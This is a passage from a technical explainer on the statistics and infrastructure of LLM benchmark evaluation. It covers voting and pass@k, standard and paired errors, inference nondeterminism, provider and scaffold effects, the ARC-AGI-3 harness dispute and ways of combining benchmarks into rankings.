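10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

All five are wrong with a probability of 0.4⁵ = 0.010, so at least one is right 99% of the time.

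Averaging scores over several sampled answers doesn't change the expected score, but it reduces random variation in the measured score. Voting tends to select the answer the model gives most often, so it lowers the expected score on a two-option question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers.

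The last measure is pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Picking out the correct attempt requires already knowing the answer, and random guessing would score 97% on two-option questions with five attempts. The measure makes more sense for programming, where tests can identify code that works.

The labels are easy to confuse. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, which developers often estimate by averaging many runs, as DeepSeek did with 64. Cons@64, short for consensus, is the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers. Pass@8 is the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports both average accuracy and pass@8 for the same eight runs of a small Qwen3 model. The average was 46.2% and pass@8 was 70.0% on AIME 2024, and they were 36.7% and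 66.7% on AIME 2025.

### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, a week after the AIME 2025 problems came out, xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on them. The text of the announcement labeled the score as cons@64, but a dispute arose over the charts, which put such scores next to single-answer scores for other companies' models. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures in percent.

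| Model | Single answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6 | – |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini when their answers are chosen by voting over 64 attempts and o3-mini gets one attempt, but they lose when each model gets one. An OpenAI employee pointed this out, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix found this not quite accurate, because OpenAI had used voting for its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with a single answer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Grok Grok* calls the light blue part of xAI's bars, which added the gain from voting, "not a fair comparison", though not a lie.

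Later that year, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported both measures for o4-mini. With access to a Python interpreter, the model scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 from one answer and 100% from a vote over eight.

Data Phoenix's single-answer figures are a fairer basis for comparing Grok 3 with o3-mini, but they come from only 30 problems.

### The standard error of a score

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

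√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198) = 0.025, or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 80% to 90%. On AIME 2025, the standard error is 7.6 points for Grok 3's 77.3% and 6.2 for o3-mini's 86.6%. The standard error of the gap between them is √(7.6² + 6.2²), or about 10 points, which is more than the gap. Averaging several runs would make these errors somewhat smaller.

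Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error measures how far the score might be from the one the model would get on the whole pool. It covers only random error, so a score can have a small standard error and still be misleading if the benchmark has faulty questions or contamination.

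The formula above is for items that are either right or wrong. For fractional scores, an evaluator should compute the variance of the item scores, divide it by n and take the square root. Miller points out that Meta's report on Llama 3 used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores too, which tends to overstate the standard error.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first. If each question gets K answers, the variance of the average score is

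(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. On 198 questions, this gives a standard error of 3.6 points with one run, 2.5 with four and 2.2 with 16. More runs can't reduce it below 2.1, because the questions stay the same. An evaluator can ignore this remaining data noise only if they care just about these particular questions. Epoch AI ran a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and still reported an error of 3 points.

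The first few extra runs are still useful, especially on a small benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their nine models with 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices during decoding. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. They consider ten runs the minimum for a reliable result. When they retested several models that other groups had built by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the gains were all within the variation of the original model's scores.

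### Related questions

The usual formula for the standard error also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a reading test has 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, and a model that understands a passage gets all five right while one that doesn't gets all five wrong. The test then gives only 20 independent results. For a score of 50%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 5 points, but the correct value is √(0.25/20), or 11.2 points.

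Real cases are less extreme, and the clustered standard error adjusts for how closely the scores in each group agree:

clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same group. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller calculated both versions of the error for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

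Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. If an evaluator runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and treats the 3,168 answers as independent, the calculated standard error for a score of 85% is 0.6 points, which is much too small. Similar mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

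### Temperature zero is not a way out

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise. In a true-or-false version of the example above, the model would then always answer a question correctly if it had done so more than half of the time at temperature 1, and would otherwise always get it wrong. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at temperature 1 (1/12 + 1/6). One run is therefore no more precise than before, and further runs no longer help. The lower temperature can also change the average score.

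Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

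The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control, and it can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Usually this has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

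Verma found much smaller variation under controlled conditions. With the same software and settings, repeated runs at temperature 0 gave different text on about two of 256 GSM8K prompts (0.86%). Even sending requests one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because servers may store and reuse part of the computation for a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) attributes differences between otherwise identical requests to this reuse.

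Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The change slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 shorter replies in a separate speed test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version, but in *LLM-42* (2026) a single request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Commercial providers have little reason to accept such slowdowns for ordinary users. Most of those tested for *ReasonBENCH* (2025), including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not let users set the random seed, which would fix the random choices but not the rounding.

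Outputs that differ in wording often give the same answer, so these rates overstate the effect on scores. An evaluator should still treat the score from a single run at temperature 0 as one of several possible scores.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Some questions are hard for nearly every model. If two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. A paired comparison uses this by computing the difference between the models on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Its variance is

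variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × covariance of the two scores

The covariance between two models' scores is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. According to Wang, a paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can, particularly once repeated runs have reduced the prediction noise.

Small benchmarks can still reliably detect only large differences between models. Miller estimates that on 198 questions, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points with one run per model, or 7.5 points with ten. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points, which are still larger than most differences between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

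In a ranking of many models, some pairs will also appear to differ by chance. Six equally good models form 15 pairs, and a test with the usual 5% threshold would find an average of 0.75 false differences among them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concludes that claims about their order need both paired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons.

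The top of a ranking can be less certain than the bottom. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, then repeated the ranking on random resamples of the prompts. The lowest-ranked model kept its place in 99% of the resamples, but the top two kept theirs in only 68%.

### Testing a two-point lead

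Suppose model A gets 170 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right and model B gets 166, in one run each. A has 85.9% and B has 83.8%, a lead of 2.0 points. With only the two published scores, the standard error of the lead is

√(0.859 × 0.141/198 + 0.838 × 0.162/198) = 0.036

or 3.6 points, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −5.0 to 9.1.

The paired test needs the answers to each question. Suppose both models are right on 158 questions and both are wrong on 20. A alone is right on 12 and B alone on 8. Only these last 20 questions distinguish the models, and the standard error of the lead is

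√(12 + 8 − (12 − 8)²/198) / 198 = 0.0225

or about 2.3 points. The interval narrows to between −2.4 and 6.4 points but still includes zero. Another way to see this is to toss a fair coin 20 times. It gives a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half of the time, so the result is no evidence that A is better.

Now imagine a benchmark with ten times as many questions and the same proportions.

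| | 198 questions | 1,980 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right / only B right | 12 / 8 | 120 / 80 |
| Lead | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval, unpaired | −5.0 to 9.1 | −0.2 to 4.3 |
| 95% interval, paired | −2.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 3.4 |

The lead on 1,980 questions is statistically significant only in the paired test, so a reader with only the two published percentages could not rule out chance.

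## Model access, serving software and agent scaffolds

Confidence intervals and paired tests account for random variation, but they can't correct an error that recurs in every run, such as a server that always cuts off long replies before they reach the answer. Such errors can arise anywhere between the evaluator's harness and the processors that run the model, and agents add more software that can change the score.

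### From a model's name to a running system

An evaluator usually selects a model by typing its name into a harness, which then writes requests in the format an API accepts. Nearly all providers accept the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so the same code works for many models, but this format may lack features that a particular model needs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gained up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in real software, by using its newer Responses API. Anthropic supports only some of its features through the common format. The largest reported difference comes from the Chinese developer MiniMax on tau-bench, where an agent serves a customer played by a second language model. Its model's scores through the company's own API and the common one differed by 23 percentage points.

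The request may then pass through an aggregator, such as OpenRouter, which offers many models from many providers through one account. The aggregator translates each request for the provider that will handle it, and can introduce its own bugs. The request then reaches the provider, which for an open model may be one of several companies offering the same weights.

The provider runs the model with inference software, also called a backend. This software loads the weights, inserts the conversation into a chat template that marks where each turn begins, splits the text into tokens and carries out the decoding. An outdated chat template can lower a score without a visible error. Large models have to be spread over several processors, and according to Epoch AI, even how they are divided has a small, measurable effect on scores.

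### One model from many providers

To measure how much the provider affects scores, Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond and changed only the provider. The models were gpt-oss 120B (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each combination. The software counted an item as wrong if the request still failed after three retries.

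Every model's score varied between providers, some more than others. Some of the smaller gaps are probably chance. Every provider got the same 198 questions, so only the variation in the model's answers matters, and under the assumptions of Miller's example the standard error is about 1.5 points after four runs. But Epoch AI also found specific faults.

| Problem | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rate limits | Several providers refused requests that arrived too quickly, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
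| Incomplete replies | AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) returned empty or cut-off replies that had not reached the token limit |
| Hidden length limits | SiliconFlow and Cerebras, among others, stopped replies earlier than their advertised limits |
| Lost settings | Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort correctly from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels |
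| Timeouts and loops | A few replies took more than ten minutes, or repeated a passage until they reached the limit |

If a model would get 80% of the questions right but 5% of its requests fail at random, its score drops to 0.95 × 80 = 76%. An evaluator can see failed requests in the logs and send them again. Epoch AI normally does this before it publishes a score, so the experiment exaggerates how much rate limits lower scores in a careful evaluation. A lost reasoning setting is harder to notice because the replies look normal, and an evaluator who runs only the "high" setting has nothing to compare them with.

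Epoch AI dropped some providers because their token limits were too low to run GPQA Diamond properly. The gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of the questions.

Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. New models often come with bugs that providers fix over the following weeks, but people most want independent scores during those weeks. The developer's own API can serve as a reference, since the developer presumably knows how to run the model. However, Epoch AI points out that the developer's API often comes with weaker data security guarantees than other providers offer, which is a problem for benchmarks that must stay private. Evaluators therefore try third-party providers until one reproduces a score they already know. This takes time and money, and it makes the independent score partly dependent on the published one.

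### Five ways to run the same weights

People who run an open model on their own machine don't need a provider, but they still have to choose inference software. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, in five software set-ups. The baseline used Hugging Face's Transformers library directly. Two others, Hugging Face's own "pipeline" and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, were layers on top of that library. The last two, vLLM and Ollama, do the calculations with their own code. All five set-ups used the same hardware and 16-bit precision.

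The six benchmarks were MMLU, TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), two forms of TruthfulQA, and two tests of social bias, BBQ and StereoSet. In the "deterministic" mode, the temperature was 0. The table shows the mean absolute difference, in points, between the scores in this mode and the baseline across 14 metrics.

| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
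| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

LangChain used the same copy of the model as the baseline, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute its 4.9-point gap on Llama to how LangChain handles prompts. Ollama uses converted weights, its own template and its own tokenizer, and the study can't separate their effects.

vLLM matched the baseline almost exactly on Llama and Gemma, but not on Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to rounding in vLLM's different calculations, but their list of default settings suggests another explanation. Hugging Face's software applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 to Qwen by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, while vLLM applies none. Neither applies a penalty to Llama or Gemma. The study's deterministic mode did not fix this setting. In another mode, all five set-ups used a penalty of 1.1, and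 Qwen's average gap on the factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7, even though that mode added random sampling.

The average score can change only slightly even when many individual answers change. For Llama, up to 40% of TruthfulQA items switched between right and wrong when the software or settings changed. For Gemma, the share was at most 13% on any benchmark.

Masoudian and colleagues also measured how much scores varied across the five set-ups as they fixed fewer settings. For each model and benchmark, they computed the variance of the scores, which were on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged these variances.

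| Mode | Average variance |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0, limit of 256 tokens | 0.00074 |
| Random sampling with the same settings everywhere | 0.00112 |
| Each program's defaults, but a limit of 256 tokens | 0.00118 |
| All of each program's defaults | 0.00190 |

The first figure is 39% of the last, and the researchers conclude that the backend itself can account for roughly 39% of the variation a user sees with default settings. If the repetition penalty does explain the Qwen result, the true share is lower. The length limit matters about as much. By default, vLLM stops after 16 new tokens and Hugging Face's software after 20, while Ollama has no limit. Setting the limit to 256 tokens for all of them lowered the variance by 38%, from 0.00190 to 0.00118.

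An evaluator can therefore remove much of this variation by setting every option explicitly. The study covers only very small models and mostly short answers, so it doesn't show how large the remaining effect would be for a leading model. Rounding differences have more chances to change an answer when the model first reasons for thousands of tokens.

### What a scaffold adds

When the task is to repair a bug, the scaffold typically gives the model the bug report, instructions and a list of tools, such as tools for running commands and editing files. The model replies with a command, perhaps to search the program for a word. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the output, and the model chooses its next step. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit. The benchmark's own tests then check the repaired program.

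The scaffold also determines what information from earlier in a run stays available to the model. When a long run produces more text than fits into the model's context window, the scaffold may drop the oldest messages, summarise them, or leave the model to keep its own notes.

Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. A score of 70% would fall to 55% if it dropped by 15 percentage points, but to 59.5% if it dropped by 15% of its value.

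Either reading is larger than most of the variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the same benchmark from three models in two scaffolds. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

Good scaffolds can also give very similar results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the data company Snorkel AI lists scores for GPT-5.5 in three agents: 84.7% in NexAU-AHE, 83.1% in Capy and 82.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. All three are among the ten best entries on the leaderboard, so the comparison excludes scaffolds in which GPT-5.5 scored poorly. The model's strength probably also helps explain the similar scores, since Epoch AI finds that scaffolds have more effect on weaker models.

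Changing the scaffold can also change the model's settings. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can neither see nor correct. A difference in scores between two of these tools may therefore partly reflect different levels of reasoning effort.

### Memory, processors and time

When an agent has to write and run programs, evaluators usually give it a container, a closed-off environment with its own share of memory and processor time. Setting up hundreds of these is difficult. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

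Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how the size of working containers affects benchmark results. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. When Anthropic ran the benchmark, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended amount but also enforced it as a strict maximum, shutting the container down as soon as a task used more. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed short peaks above that amount.

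Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six different resource allowances, keeping the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of the tasks under strict limits, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

The share of tasks solved rose by 6 points in total between strict resource limits and no limits. Up to three times the recommended resources, it changed by no more than chance would explain, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6, so avoided crashes could account for less than half of the gain even if every one had become a success. Anthropic's explanation is that a large allowance lets the agent use methods that are impossible with a small one.

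One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works if there is plenty of memory, but in a small container the installation uses up the memory before the agent has written any of the solution. Other language models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and succeed in either container. The memory limit can therefore determine which of two language models scores higher, and each result would fairly describe how they perform with that much memory.

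The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. The effect went in the same direction for the other Claude models Anthropic tried, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. Its staff have also noticed that scores change with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they have not formally measured this.

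Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit at which the system shuts the container down. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount meets both conditions. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their set-ups. This threshold is sensible for benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, but it is based on two benchmarks and one company's models, and benchmarks with heavier computations might need a wider margin.

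Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Any change in resources now counts as a new major version, and models must now be rerun to receive a score on the new version.

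### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

The choice of scaffold made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by playing it, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people who played the same games.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's scaffold. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

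OpenAI reran the public games with two features of its Responses API: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier thoughts available, and compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize now tests models with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports scores and costs for both harnesses on the foundation's semi-private games.

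| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, approximate cost | Provider Adapter, approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter and with reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard set-up. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so compaction probably accounts for most of the gain at that level. ARC Prize did not test compaction and retained reasoning separately.

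*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter in November 2026 and 70.3% in the standard set-up. The table compares it with two rivals.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores that does not name the set-up. Its scores for the other two models match those Faisal gives for the adapter, so Claude's score almost certainly comes from an adapter too. If so, Claude leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under standard conditions but trails it by 2 points when each model has its own provider's features. The adapter scores are all so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models, while the standard scores span 31 points.

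It is easy to mix up the two kinds of score. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening paragraph, and many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done the same, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. ARC Prize's own list of results still has the two incompatible scores in one column.

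An earlier comparison had a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Claude's score is from the official leaderboard, but OpenAI's came from running its own scaffold on the public games. Even in the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher on the public games than on the leaderboard (13.3% against 7.8%).

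### Equal conditions or best conditions

ARC Prize gives every model the same standard set-up so that a developer's surrounding software can't explain why one model does better than another. The interface supplies all the information a game requires, and the model has to select what to retain. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Outsiders can also rerun a shared scaffold and compare new models with old ones.

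The weakness of this argument is that the same interface can suit some models much better than others, as with the two answer formats in OLMES. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its products supply that reasoning. Removing it tests GPT-5.6 Sol in a situation it was not built for and few users will create. Whether the conditions were equal was also disputed. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Anthropic's API already offered.

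OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the settings of its own products. This is better for finding out whether a model can do a certain job at all, since a low score from an unsuitable scaffold is no evidence that it can't. Those settings are also closer to what customers get.

But a score under the best conditions also depends on how hard someone has worked to find them. TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold in which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. The model was the same, so the improvement reflects Nvidia's engineering as well as Claude's ability. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting it until the benchmark score goes up. The company with the most engineers would have an advantage, and its gains might not carry over to other tasks.

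François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a limit on such tuning in his reply to OpenAI. He rules out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these conditions. Chollet concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but accepts this as long as evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

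This rule seems reasonable, but it is hard to enforce. An outsider can check whether a feature is open to all customers, but not whether its developers had the benchmark in mind when they designed it. Under the rule, a provider that manages long conversations well will also get higher scores than one that doesn't. For customers who plan to use that provider's API, this ability is part of what they are paying for.

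Reporting both scores avoids having to settle the question and shows how much each model depends on having its context managed for it. GPT-6.2 Astra depends on this more, gaining about 30 points from the adapter, compared with about 17 for Claude Fable 5.2. The standard scores are more relevant to a company that plans to put several models behind its own simple interface. If it will use each provider's full API instead, it can learn more from the adapter scores, unless the adapter scores are all close to 100%.

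ARC Prize has committed to publishing both, with labels. This is expensive. At maximum effort, the two tests of GPT-6 Astra together cost about $43,000. For evaluators who can afford only one, Epoch AI suggests a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

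## Combining many benchmarks into one ranking

Even when scores are measured well, different models often come first on different benchmarks. GPT-4 came first overall in HELM Lite's first results, but five other models each had the top score on at least one scenario. Llama 2 70B, for example, was best at answering questions without a source passage. Evaluators combine mixed results like these into an aggregate index, which gives each model a single number, and rank the models by it. The method used to combine the scores can change which model comes first.

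### Averages and win rates

For a suite of S benchmarks, the simplest index is the plain average:

plain average = (1/S) × Σ score

Another option is to average BIG-bench's normalised scores, which are 0 at a benchmark's low score and 100 at its high score:

rescaled average = (1/S) × Σ normalised score

The invented scores below show how the two can disagree. The low score is the score expected from guessing, which is 0 on the first two benchmarks and 50 on the third, because its questions are yes-or-no. The high score is 100 on every benchmark.

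| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Plain average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 76 | 70 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| B | 78 | 72 | 75 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 73 | 69.3 | 60.3 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 71 | 63.7 | 54.0 |

A leads on the plain average and B on the rescaled one. Rescaling removes credit for guessing, but it also doubles every gap on the third benchmark. B's 5-point lead there becomes 10 points, which is more than A's 4-point leads on the other two combined.

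Both averages count each benchmark equally, regardless of how many questions it has. In *Average Column*, DaytonaPhil, a user of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, called the leaderboard's average "statistically invalid" and asked for its removal. The maintainers kept it because they wanted each task to count as one block. That choice is defensible because a benchmark with 10,000 questions would otherwise far outweigh one with 200.

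HELM Lite had a harder problem, because its scenarios use different metrics. Some count exact matches, while the translation scenario measures overlap with a reference translation. Liang and colleagues liked the simplicity of an average but thought it dubious to average such different quantities. They used the mean win rate instead. With M models in the comparison, it is

mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ (number of other models beaten) / (M − 1)

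Win rates depend only on the order of the models on each scenario, so the metrics don't need a common scale. The drawback is that adding or removing a model can change the win rates of the others.

Suppose an evaluator first compares only A and B from the table. A wins on two benchmarks of three, so A has a mean win rate of 0.67 and B has 0.33. Then the evaluator adds C and D. The order is A, B, C, D on the first two benchmarks and B, C, D, A on the third:

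A: (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67

B: (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78

B now leads, although no score has changed. C and D always rank directly below B, as smaller versions of the same model might. A developer could therefore move B above A by entering two weaker models from B's family. HELM Lite's list included several such families, including Llama 2 in three sizes, though there is no sign that anyone added models for this purpose.

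The win rate also ignores margins. A is last on the third benchmark by one point. If that benchmark has 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so A's last place could easily be due to chance.

By December 2025, Stanford CRFM was ranking the models in HELM Arabic by mean score, probably because of a weakness in win rates. Liang and colleagues had acknowledged when they introduced HELM Lite that readers cannot interpret a win rate without knowing the full set of models. A model's mean score stays the same when new models join a leaderboard. But averaging brings back the problem of mixed metrics, so the evaluator again has to decide how much a point on one benchmark is worth on another.

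### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Averages and win rates work best when every model has been tested on every benchmark, which is rare outside a single suite. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only 19% of the possible combinations. Averaging the available scores would favour models that had been tested on easy benchmarks.

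Their solution, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks at the same time. It resembles the Rasch model that HELM uses for adaptive testing, but it treats a whole benchmark as one item and adds a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is again 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly it rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, as long as their capability is close to the benchmark's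 difficulty.

Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared if other models have been tested on both. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1, and a model with a capability of 150 scores 73% on P and 27% on Q. The formula then gives P a difficulty of 140 and Q a difficulty of 160. If model X scores 50% on P and model Y scores 50% on Q, X has a capability of 140 and Y has a capability of 160, although averaging their available scores would rank them equally.

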